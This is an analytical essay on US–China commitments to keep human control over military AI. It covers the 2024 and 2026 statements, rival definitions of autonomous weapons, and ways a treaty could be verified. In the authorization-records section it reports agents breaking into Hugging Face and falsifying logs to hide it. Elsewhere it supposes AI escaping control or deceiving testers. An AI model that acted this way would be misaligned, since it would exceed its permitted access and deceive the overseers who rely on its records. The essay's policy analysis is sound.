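The three bilateral commitments belong in the bottom row of the eight combinations, beside the balance of power and well below the US–Soviet arms treaties. Binding commitments on AI would probably require years of negotiation and, for a treaty, a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. More precise non-binding commitments would only require the two governments to agree on the wording, since a non-binding text can include numbers, as the Helsinki Final Act did for military maneuvers.

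### The decision to use nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting.

This is the clearest of the four commitments, because it concerns a single, rare decision that each country reserves for a few leaders. Officials may disagree about what human control requires, but a computer with the power to launch missiles on its own would violate the statement under any interpretation.

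A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be tempted to build a computer system that could retaliate without them. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system during the Cold War, but chose one called Perimeter, which left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

The statement is much less clear about AI systems that advise the people who decide. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data, reports a 95 percent chance that missiles are on their way and recommends a response. The president has ten minutes and no independent way to check the warning. The president still makes the decision, so on a narrow reading a human is in control, but most of what the president knows about the possible attack comes from the system. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further than the joint statement. It promised to keep a human "in the loop"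 for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which would cover at least some of the warning system.

The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything, which made the promise shallow in the terms of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. It could still be useful if either government later came under pressure to automate, but a future president could abandon it without breaking any law.

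Russia did not take part in the 2024 statement. The joint declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

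### A channel for undefined incidents

After Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

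The United States and China did not use the same name for AI. The Trump administration calls it "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the talks as covering an "AI dialogue" that the two countries could continue, and reported that even Trump spoke of "artificial intelligence". In its account of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xinhua reported that Trump spoke of "super intelligence", while Xi still spoke of AI.

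The difference matters only if a commitment depends on the term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and almost no weapon now in use would qualify. If a later agreement restricted what super intelligence may do, a government could argue that the restriction did not cover the ordinary software in its drones. The ABM Treaty allowed a similar argument because its English text said "develop" where the Russian said "create".

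A more immediate problem is that reports of the deal do not define "incident". An American AI system might escape its developers' control and break into a Chinese company's network. Criminals might use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital. A system might try to deceive its testers in a laboratory without harming anyone outside. The two governments could easily disagree about which of these to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. If Washington reported every such attack as an incident, Beijing would probably see the channel as a place for accusations.

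The United States and the Soviet Union described the incidents covered by a 1971 agreement more fully. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The parties still had to use judgment, but they knew what kind of event the agreement covered.

Vague wording does less harm in a promise to talk than in a limit on weapons. Reporting something trivial wastes a telephone call, but a government that wrongly concludes its rival has broken a weapons limit may start arming. The greater danger with a promise to talk is that a government will not report an incident at all. If it has lost control of an AI system, it may be embarrassed or afraid of revealing a secret program, and it can tell itself that the event was not really an incident. The other side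 may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. They also had trade, oil shipments and Iran's nuclear program to discuss, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways:

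1. humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
2. SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
3. "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A government that tried to carry out these commitments would get different instructions from each.

| What an AI system does | Humans involved in any decision | No autonomy for major actions | Humans involved in launching major operations |
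|---|---|---|---|
| Reroutes a supply convoy without asking anyone | Breach | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shoots down a missile after a sailor has switched it on | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Picks targets for a week in an offensive that a general ordered | Probably a breach | Probably a breach | Allowed |
| Recommends bombing a headquarters, which an officer approves in seconds | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
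| Starts a missile attack without a human order | Breach | Breach | Breach |

On a strict reading of the first version, both countries probably break the agreement every day, since armed forces leave many routine choices to software. Warships also carry guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew turns on its automatic mode. A rival could learn little from a breach that everyone commits. But if turning on the gun counts as human involvement, the first version permits almost anything, because a person turns on nearly every machine.

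The third version is easier to satisfy because it concerns only how an operation begins. A general could order an offensive on Monday and let an AI system choose every target until Friday. The second version would probably forbid this, which makes it the most demanding of the three in a serious war. But what it forbids depends on what the two governments regard as "major" and "autonomous".

The two governments could measure a major action by the number of troops or by the expected deaths. A single missile that kills an enemy's defense minister would be small by either measure, since it involves few troops and one death, but it could start a war. The Helsinki negotiators faced an easier version of the problem and solved it by setting a threshold of 25,000 troops. Neither government has given a figure for AI, and "major" was still undefined nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, when Udinmwen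 (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 statement. An officer who reads a message about what an AI system is doing is involved, even if the officer has no time to stop the system. In the first version, AI makes the decision and a human only has to take some part in it. In two years, the American–Chinese commitments had expanded from nuclear weapons to military action in general, but the role they reserved for people may have become smaller.

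A television interview can't fairly be read as closely as a treaty. Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and he may have been loosely paraphrasing a single idea, that people should decide whether to start a war. But people have only such paraphrases to go on, and an engineer designing a targeting system or an intelligence analyst judging a Chinese one needs to know which version the leaders meant.

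Trump's remarks were vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece. At a press conference on 20 November he said that the two countries were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump was describing a future agreement, although Bessent had described one that already existed. The White House had not replied to questions about the agreement when Frudd (2026) wrote his report, *Bessent*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the summit of the Group of 20 major economies in Miami.

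### The Chinese account of the meeting

The Chinese readout records a different commitment. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). His wording covers civilian as well as military AI and sets no threshold such as "major". The readout does not mention military decisions.

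It also presents the sentence as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed. Xinhua records one agreement from the meeting, which was to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the two governments had used since May. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

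The omission is only weak evidence that Xi did not agree to what Bessent described. Xinhua published its readout the day before Bessent's interview, so it was not a response to him. The readout also left out the trade truce and American controls on computer chips, both very important to the relationship. Xi might have accepted a remark by Trump about military decisions without either official account recording it. But if China later used an AI system in a way that Washington considered a breach, Chinese officials could reply that their government had never published such a promise. By contrast, the American definition of a heavy missile was in writing, although Moscow never accepted it.

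The same two governments were much more exact about trade. The Straits Times reported that their earlier meetings in 2026 produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions and a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. China had also promised particular purchases of American farm goods, so reporters could compare what it bought with what it had promised, which they could not do for AI. Reuters reported after Shenzhen that China was on track to buy the promised soybeans but had bought only a fraction of the other goods.

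The contrast suggests that the leaders' style does not fully explain the vagueness about AI. Negotiators can count soybeans, and a delay in deliveries threatens neither country's security. It is much harder to decide what to count in an AI system, so negotiators may have found no quantity to put in the agreement. Or officials in both countries may not have wanted a precise commitment while the technology is changing.

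### What each military already allows

Any fuller agreement would have to fit definitions that the two governments have written separately. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

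American diplomats have explained in Geneva that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. On this view, a commander who understands a weapon and decides when and where to release it may have exercised enough judgment, even if no person approves each shot.

"Appropriate" is a standard, but the Pentagon has senior officials to apply it. They must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Their decisions can give the word a settled meaning inside the department, much as court decisions do for "due care". Chinese officials take no part in these reviews and do not see most of the results, so a standard that works well within one government can still be too vague for an agreement between two.

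China told the Geneva negotiators in 2022 which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. Its working paper lists five characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human being intervenes or has control during the whole of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills or injures regardless of the conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities can grow beyond what people expected.

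Under China's definition, a weapon apparently has to have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, so one that can be switched off or that attacks only tanks does not. Generals have little use for a weapon that they can't stop and that will attack anyone, so China could accept a ban on the whole category while giving up almost nothing. Its definition is more precise than the American one but probably restrains less. China had also said in 2018 that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

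Suppose a drone searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds without asking its operator, though the operator can call it back. Under the American directive, it is an autonomous weapon that reviewers could approve. Under the Chinese paper, it is acceptable because someone can stop it and it does not attack indiscriminately. The two governments use very different words, but both could permit this drone. They could probably agree quickly on a common definition of unacceptable weapons if it excluded everything either plans to build.

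The Geneva negotiators have aimed for a broader agreement. Their 2025 working text covered any weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks, a definition that includes the drone. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the "judgment" that the United States prefers with the "control" that many other governments want, and "context-appropriate" lets each army decide how much of either it needs. Climate negotiators use similar devices to agree on a text without resolving a disagreement.

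Parts of the draft are more specific. It lists ways of keeping human control, including limits on a weapon's targets and on the length, area and scale of its operation. A treaty could set some of these limits as numbers, such as a maximum of two hours or ten square kilometers, but the draft lets each state choose its own.

The group's 2023 mandate was to work out elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The review conference of November 2026 gave governments two more years to work on autonomous weapons and again left the legal force of the result undecided. Leaving this open allows governments that want a treaty to keep negotiating with those that want only guidelines. It also makes drafting harder, because governments do not yet know whether they are writing a treaty or guidelines, and a state may accept a strict sentence in guidelines that it would reject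 in a treaty.

The need for consensus gives the United States, China and Russia each a veto, but they have not always used it to block limits on new weapons. In 1995 the members of the same convention banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Both China and the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyesight. But the ban covered a narrow class of weapon with few essential uses, and it left armies free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon, so negotiators would struggle to find a part of it that armed forces could give up as easily.

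### Positions on global AI rules

The two governments also disagree about who should make rules for AI. China has generally supported international institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. Two months later, the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

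Trump is more open to rules that only the two countries make. After the summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At his press conference he said the guardrails would be between "the two of us". KJZZ described this as a new move for a president who had insisted regulation would help China catch up.

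China supports international institutions, but its cooperation could be limited to sharing technology and setting standards, which would leave it the sole judge of its military systems. Neither of the two governments has offered an outside body the authority to decide what human control means in its own armed forces, so their positions on delegating to a third party are closer than their speeches suggest.

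The United States also has ways to restrain Chinese AI without an agreement. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. If he is right, Beijing has some reason to be cautious about exact limits, because they could preserve an American lead. Washington also has reason to be cautious, since the same limits could slow the country that is ahead.

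### Whether a vague commitment can become a norm

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, examined a similar phrase that had become popular in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many states supported meaningful human control and few opposed it, but Crootof pointed out that they had not agreed on what it required. One state might think a person must approve each of a weapon's actions, another that a person need only watch and be able to intervene, and a third that the people who programmed the weapon had already provided the control.

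The drone that hunts tanks fails the first test, passes the second only if its operator can see what it is doing in time to recall it, and easily passes the third. All three states could therefore sincerely endorse the same sentence and build different weapons.

Vague wording had helped the phrase "meaningful human control" attract broad support, and Crootof argued that the existing laws of war could give it a minimum meaning. Those laws require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. A reading that allowed states to use weapons in breach of these duties would conflict with law that already binds them, so interpreters should reject it. States could then build on this minimum as they learned more about the technology.

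This is a good reason to prefer some readings of the phrase to others, but it does less to restrain rivals, because the minimum consists of duties they already have under the laws of war. Those laws also do not address the main danger in some of the examples. An AI system that attacks a purely military target may comply with all of them and still start a war that neither government wanted. Each government would also still interpret the minimum for itself.

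Vague agreements have sometimes led to precise ones, as the ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol. A government that has publicly accepted the principle of human control may also find it awkward to oppose every proposal to define that control. Officials who favor restraint can cite the principle in arguments with colleagues, and legislators can write it into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the American military adopts AI. Frudd reported that Congress had not passed either by late November. China's legislature is unlikely to impose such limits on its armed forces against the leadership's wishes, so pressure from legislators would mainly affect the United States.

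The ozone example is encouraging, but cutting its use of damaging chemicals faster than its neighbors did not make a country easier to attack. A country might lose battles if it kept people in charge of quick military decisions and its rival did not, so it would want to know that the rival was accepting the same delay. Linos and Pegram's finding that weak recommendations made little difference to human rights agencies is discouraging even without rivalry.

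There was also little sign by late November that the Shenzhen understanding had affected any weapons program. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead. A country can compete in AI while keeping people in charge of its weapons, and he may have meant only that. But if the agreement required either side to give up something useful, some official would probably have mentioned it. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar of Chinese politics quoted in the Reuters analysis of the summit, thought Beijing had achieved its aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

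A few days or weeks is too little time to show whether a norm is forming. Better evidence would be an American directive or Chinese military regulation that cites the understanding, or a weapon that either country redesigns because of it. An accusation of a breach would also be informative, since the accusing government would have to say what it thinks was promised. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has the best prospects of producing such evidence because its central case is clear, neither government has an obvious wish to let a machine make a launch decision, and officials could extend it to warning systems one step at a time.

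The longer the two governments wait to define the broader promises, the more likely the definitions are to fit weapons they already have, as the definition of a heavy missile did in SALT II. If the new American command acquires thousands of drones that choose their own targets, American negotiators will want a definition of "major military action" that excludes those drones, and Chinese negotiators will want the same for theirs.

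## What a checkable limit on AI delegation would require

No written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the understanding on military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. To turn this understanding into a limit that each could check, the two governments would first have to decide what to limit. They could ban one specific act, such as launching a nuclear weapon without a human decision. They could cap the computation used to train an AI system, or count physical things such as chips, data centers and drones. Or they could require each side to record who authorized a decision.

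The history of arms control suggests four questions to ask about each candidate:

- Can the parties define it so that both would classify the same case in the same way?
- Can a rival observe it without learning secrets?
- Can a state evade it cheaply?
- Will it still track the danger after the technology changes?

New START's warhead limit did well on the first two questions. The Washington Naval Treaty did badly on the third, because navies could build large cruisers instead of battleships. SALT I did badly on the fourth, because it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

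| Limit | Definition | What an inspector would see | Cheapest evasion | After the technology changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear launch without a human decision | Clear, if the parties list the steps a person must take | Crews, locks and procedures, but not all the software | Keep a person who approves whatever a computer recommends | Still relevant |
| Ceiling on training computation | Exact | Chips, power use, code and data | Find a training method that needs fewer operations | Probably stale within a few years |
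| Count of chips, data centers or weapon platforms | Exact for chips, harder for platforms | Buildings, serial numbers and airframes | Spread chips over small sites, or build platforms just below the threshold | Each chip or drone can do more |
| Records of who authorized a decision | Depends on what counts as authorizing | Ranks, times and the advice on the screen | Approve without reading, or forge the record | Still relevant |

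Limits on computation and chips are the easiest to define, but they are only loosely related to which decisions people hand over to AI. A limit can still be useful without covering everything. Scharre and Lamberth argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, but that limits on specific uses might be possible.

### Why AI delegation is harder to count than missiles

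Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable test that experts can check against an objective standard.

Two drones from the same production line may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for an operator to approve each target, so no photograph or radiation detector can distinguish them. Even if an inspector examines the software and finds that it requires approval, the owner can change the setting after the inspector leaves. Changing the software on a thousand drones may take one update, whereas adding a warhead to a missile takes a crew, equipment and a spare warhead.

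Inspectors could ask for hardware that makes such changes harder. Secure boot is a chip feature that lets a device start only with approved system software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it on the chips in large data centers, provided that inspectors can detect tampering. A general would probably be much less willing to have it on a weapon, because a component that a rival had helped to vet might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon in war.

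People can also hand over decisions to AI without changing any equipment. An officer who reviews 200 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift has more than two minutes for each. If a faster system produces 2,000, the officer has about 14 seconds for each and may start approving them all. An outside observer would see the same officer at the same screen. A ministry or company may likewise begin to follow an AI system's advice on budgets or hiring without leaving any trace a foreign government could find. Often nobody will have decided to delegate, so there will be no order for a spy to steal.

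### A ban on one act

The Biden–Xi promise of human control over nuclear use came close to naming a specific act. The next sentence of the American account, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, says military AI should develop in a "prudent and responsible manner". An analyst would have some idea what evidence could show a breach of the first commitment, but almost no idea what could show a breach of the second.

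Negotiators could make "human control" more precise by listing what a person has to do. A treaty might require two people to enter separate codes before any nuclear launch, and forbid either government from storing those codes on a computer. A government with a system that could enter both codes itself would then be in breach, and nobody would have to decide how much control is enough.

An inspector at a missile base could watch a crew practice the procedure and examine the locks. But this would not rule out a computer sending a launch order by another route. To do that, the inspector would have to trace the whole command network, which would show a rival where to attack it. This is an extreme form of the openness problem, and governments would almost certainly refuse. They would have to rely instead on intelligence, defectors and each other's published doctrine.

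The repeated game suggests when such weak evidence could be enough. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of discovering a secret automatic system and never raises a false alarm. With the earlier values for the agreement's benefits and the states' patience, a government that cheats for a year expects to lose 0.45, or about half a year of the agreement's benefits. The ban would therefore restrain a government only if a year of secret automation were worth less than that.

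That may be true of nuclear launches. An automatic system that nobody knows about does not deter anyone, so a government that built one for deterrence would have reason to reveal it. A government might still want a secret one in case it lost its leaders. The same ban would be much weaker for ordinary combat, where an army could secretly benefit from automation every day.

The definition would also last, because better AI will not change what a nuclear launch is. But better AI may give leaders more reason to trust a computer's warning, and two people who enter their codes because of an instruction on a screen would comply with the rule.

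### Records of who authorized a decision

Records could provide some evidence of how people use AI advice. For each decision on an agreed list, a government would record who made it, when, what the AI system had recommended and how long the person took to respond. An inspector examining a disputed strike might find that a colonel had approved it four minutes after seeing the recommendation.

Governments would not want to show such records routinely, because they reveal tactics and the speed of command. They could instead exchange digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the files. If anyone alters a file, it no longer matches its code. The code does not reveal the file's contents, as long as the sender has added random digits to the file before calculating it. Each side could keep its records secret and open one only in a dispute. The other side could then check that the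 record had not changed since the fingerprint was exchanged.

It could not check whether the record was true when it was made. A government that let a computer choose a target could also let it enter a colonel's approval. AI systems may also falsify records without being told to. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

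Officers could easily comply with the letter of a rule requiring human approval of AI recommendations without considering each one. If a colonel has 2,000 decisions to make in a shift, the record will show quick approvals. Negotiators could require at least 30 seconds for each, but officers might simply wait 30 seconds before clicking. A long series of records would be more informative. If officers approved all of 10,000 recommendations, either the system was very good or nobody was exercising judgment. Inspectors could find out which by secretly adding bad recommendations to a test, though a military would have to allow such tests.

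Researchers have paid much less attention to these records than to hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed AI agreements into categories. Several cover permission to train a model or use chips, but none covers records of who authorized a military decision.

### A ceiling on training computation

Most of these proposals are meant to stop developers from building dangerous AI systems, regardless of which decisions people would delegate to those systems. The most detailed treaty text among them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that argues superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that the United States and China would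 lead. They concede that there is no political will for it yet.

Their main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

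They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. National laws also lack such limits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no prohibition that takes effect at a specified level of capability.

The draft relies heavily on counting rules. Developers can do arithmetic with fewer digits to save time, so the draft counts the operations they performed or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. All training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as further training. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so they don't have to prove its intentions.

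A second limit supports the first by requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. With 16 such chips, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run on an unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be practical. Like New START, the draft requires a database. The parties must list the location, type and number of chips in it and update it at least every 90 days.

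Inspectors would see much more than they did under New START. Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to all its code and training data. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they read. Like letting missile inspectors examine a warhead, this would risk revealing secrets, in this case the training methods that give some companies an advantage over their rivals.

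The ceiling would also leave much AI delegation unrestricted. An air force could comply while letting an older model choose all its targets. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems may often be good enough for narrow military uses. The ceiling would limit delegation only indirectly, by slowing the arrival of systems that governments might want to hand more decisions to.

### How a compute ceiling goes stale

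A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations stays the same while researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer. If a model needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years it needs C₀/rᵗ. It passes under a ceiling *L* after

t = ln(C₀/L) / ln(r) years.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a figure from earlier research, a threefold fall each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate of sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability rises with computation alone, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at different sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. But the estimates differed greatly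 between the three families, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year.

The table shows what happens to a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The last column assumes that 16 H100 chips sustain the speed given in the draft's commentary and have enough memory for the job.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | Time until the model passes under 10²⁴ | Training time on 16 chips after three years |
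|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | Never | 20 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years | 9 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 years | 5 weeks |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months | Under 2 hours |

At the sixfold rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 216 in three years. Training that was ten times over the limit would then be legal with the inspectors' approval, and a small unmonitored cluster could do it in about five weeks. The fiftyfold case is much less credible because it comes from the Llama 3.1 models, whose results Ho and colleagues found suspicious. Even the threefold rate would make the ceiling out of date in about two years, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

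The obvious remedy is to lower the limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency do this to compensate for better methods. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If one of them had just discovered a more efficient training method, it could keep its advantage by withholding approval.

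Negotiators could avoid this by writing an automatic reduction into the treaty, so that a party would need the other's consent to stop the ceiling from falling. If the ceiling fell threefold each year and the actual rate was sixfold, the model in the example would stay above the ceiling for 3.3 years instead of 1.3. The parties would still have to revise the schedule, but they would have more time to do so, and a delay in the talks would weaken the limit more slowly.

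Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods, because a single discovery can outpace any schedule. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. But research is even harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It suggests secure channels for whistleblowers and systematic reading of scientific publications, which nuclear inspectors already do. These measures could catch a large program or a researcher who wants recognition, but probably not a small team that keeps its work secret.

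### Finding the chips

A lower ceiling catches more of the dangerous training, but a violator needs fewer chips to exceed it and can hide them more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to such sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the third to fail first as the ceiling falls.

The other two tasks are easier because the industry is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow new chips from a few factories. At a monitored site, they could cut the power if all other checks failed. But China is building its own supply chain, so the number of factories to watch may grow.

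Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, in a project that looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Not all of these are hidden, but a government that wanted to conceal some would have many to choose from.

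Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because large cooling systems are hard to disguise. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the chip speed they assume, 1,000 chips could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. The ceiling therefore already prohibits some training that inspectors might not be able to find.

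States could also hide chips in unusual places, such as under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal chips there, a question that had received little serious study. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

A treaty could instead count weapon platforms, which are closer to the decisions at issue in Shenzhen. Inspectors can't tell from the outside which drones choose their own targets, but the parties could agree to count every armed drone above a certain weight as autonomous. New START used a similar rule for bombers. Analysts could check the limit by counting airframes at bases, and a software update would not change the total.

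But the limit would also restrict remotely piloted drones, and a state could still hand more decisions to each drone. Each side would have a reason to build many drones just below the threshold. Small drones are cheap to make, and Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their dead zone. A count seems more practical for large uncrewed aircraft and warships, though these may not be the most dangerous autonomous weapons.

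### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data center does not show what its owner uses it for. Baker and colleagues divide that problem into declared and undeclared activity. Inspectors have to check that the declared work took place and obeyed the rules. They also have to check that declared data centers did no other work and that there are no hidden ones. A cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching the violations covered by three of these checks and a 20 percent chance of catching those covered by the fourth, the cheat's risk of discovery would be close to 20 percent.

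Suppose a company declares that 10,000 chips spent a month answering customers' questions, but 2,500 of them secretly trained a banned model. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the declared work and find that it is genuine. They also find that the declared work should have taken only three-quarters of the chips' time, although power meters show that all the chips were busy. The company then has to account for the other quarter. It could claim that its software was inefficient. To judge that claim, the inspectors would need a good estimate of how efficient such work can be, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

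They propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

A cheat who fooled one layer of verification might not fool another. Chip features could reveal the most, but a government may distrust the company that made the chips. Sensors and some interception devices could work with existing hardware. Whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

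This approach could reduce the openness problem that stopped earlier agreements. Inspectors would send their tests to a computer that both sides had secured, which would run them on the model and report only whether the model passed. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. But the partners in that pilot wanted it to work, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break the security of current chips.

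Later research looks for methods that require less trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data center connects to the outside world, so inspectors would not need a trusted device on every chip. Someone would still have to work out from the records whether the activity was allowed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing simpler checks, such as video inspections of data centers, on exported chips before using the checks in a treaty. These checks detect violations but do not stop them.

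*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centers by human inspectors as feasible with current methods, but the visits take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

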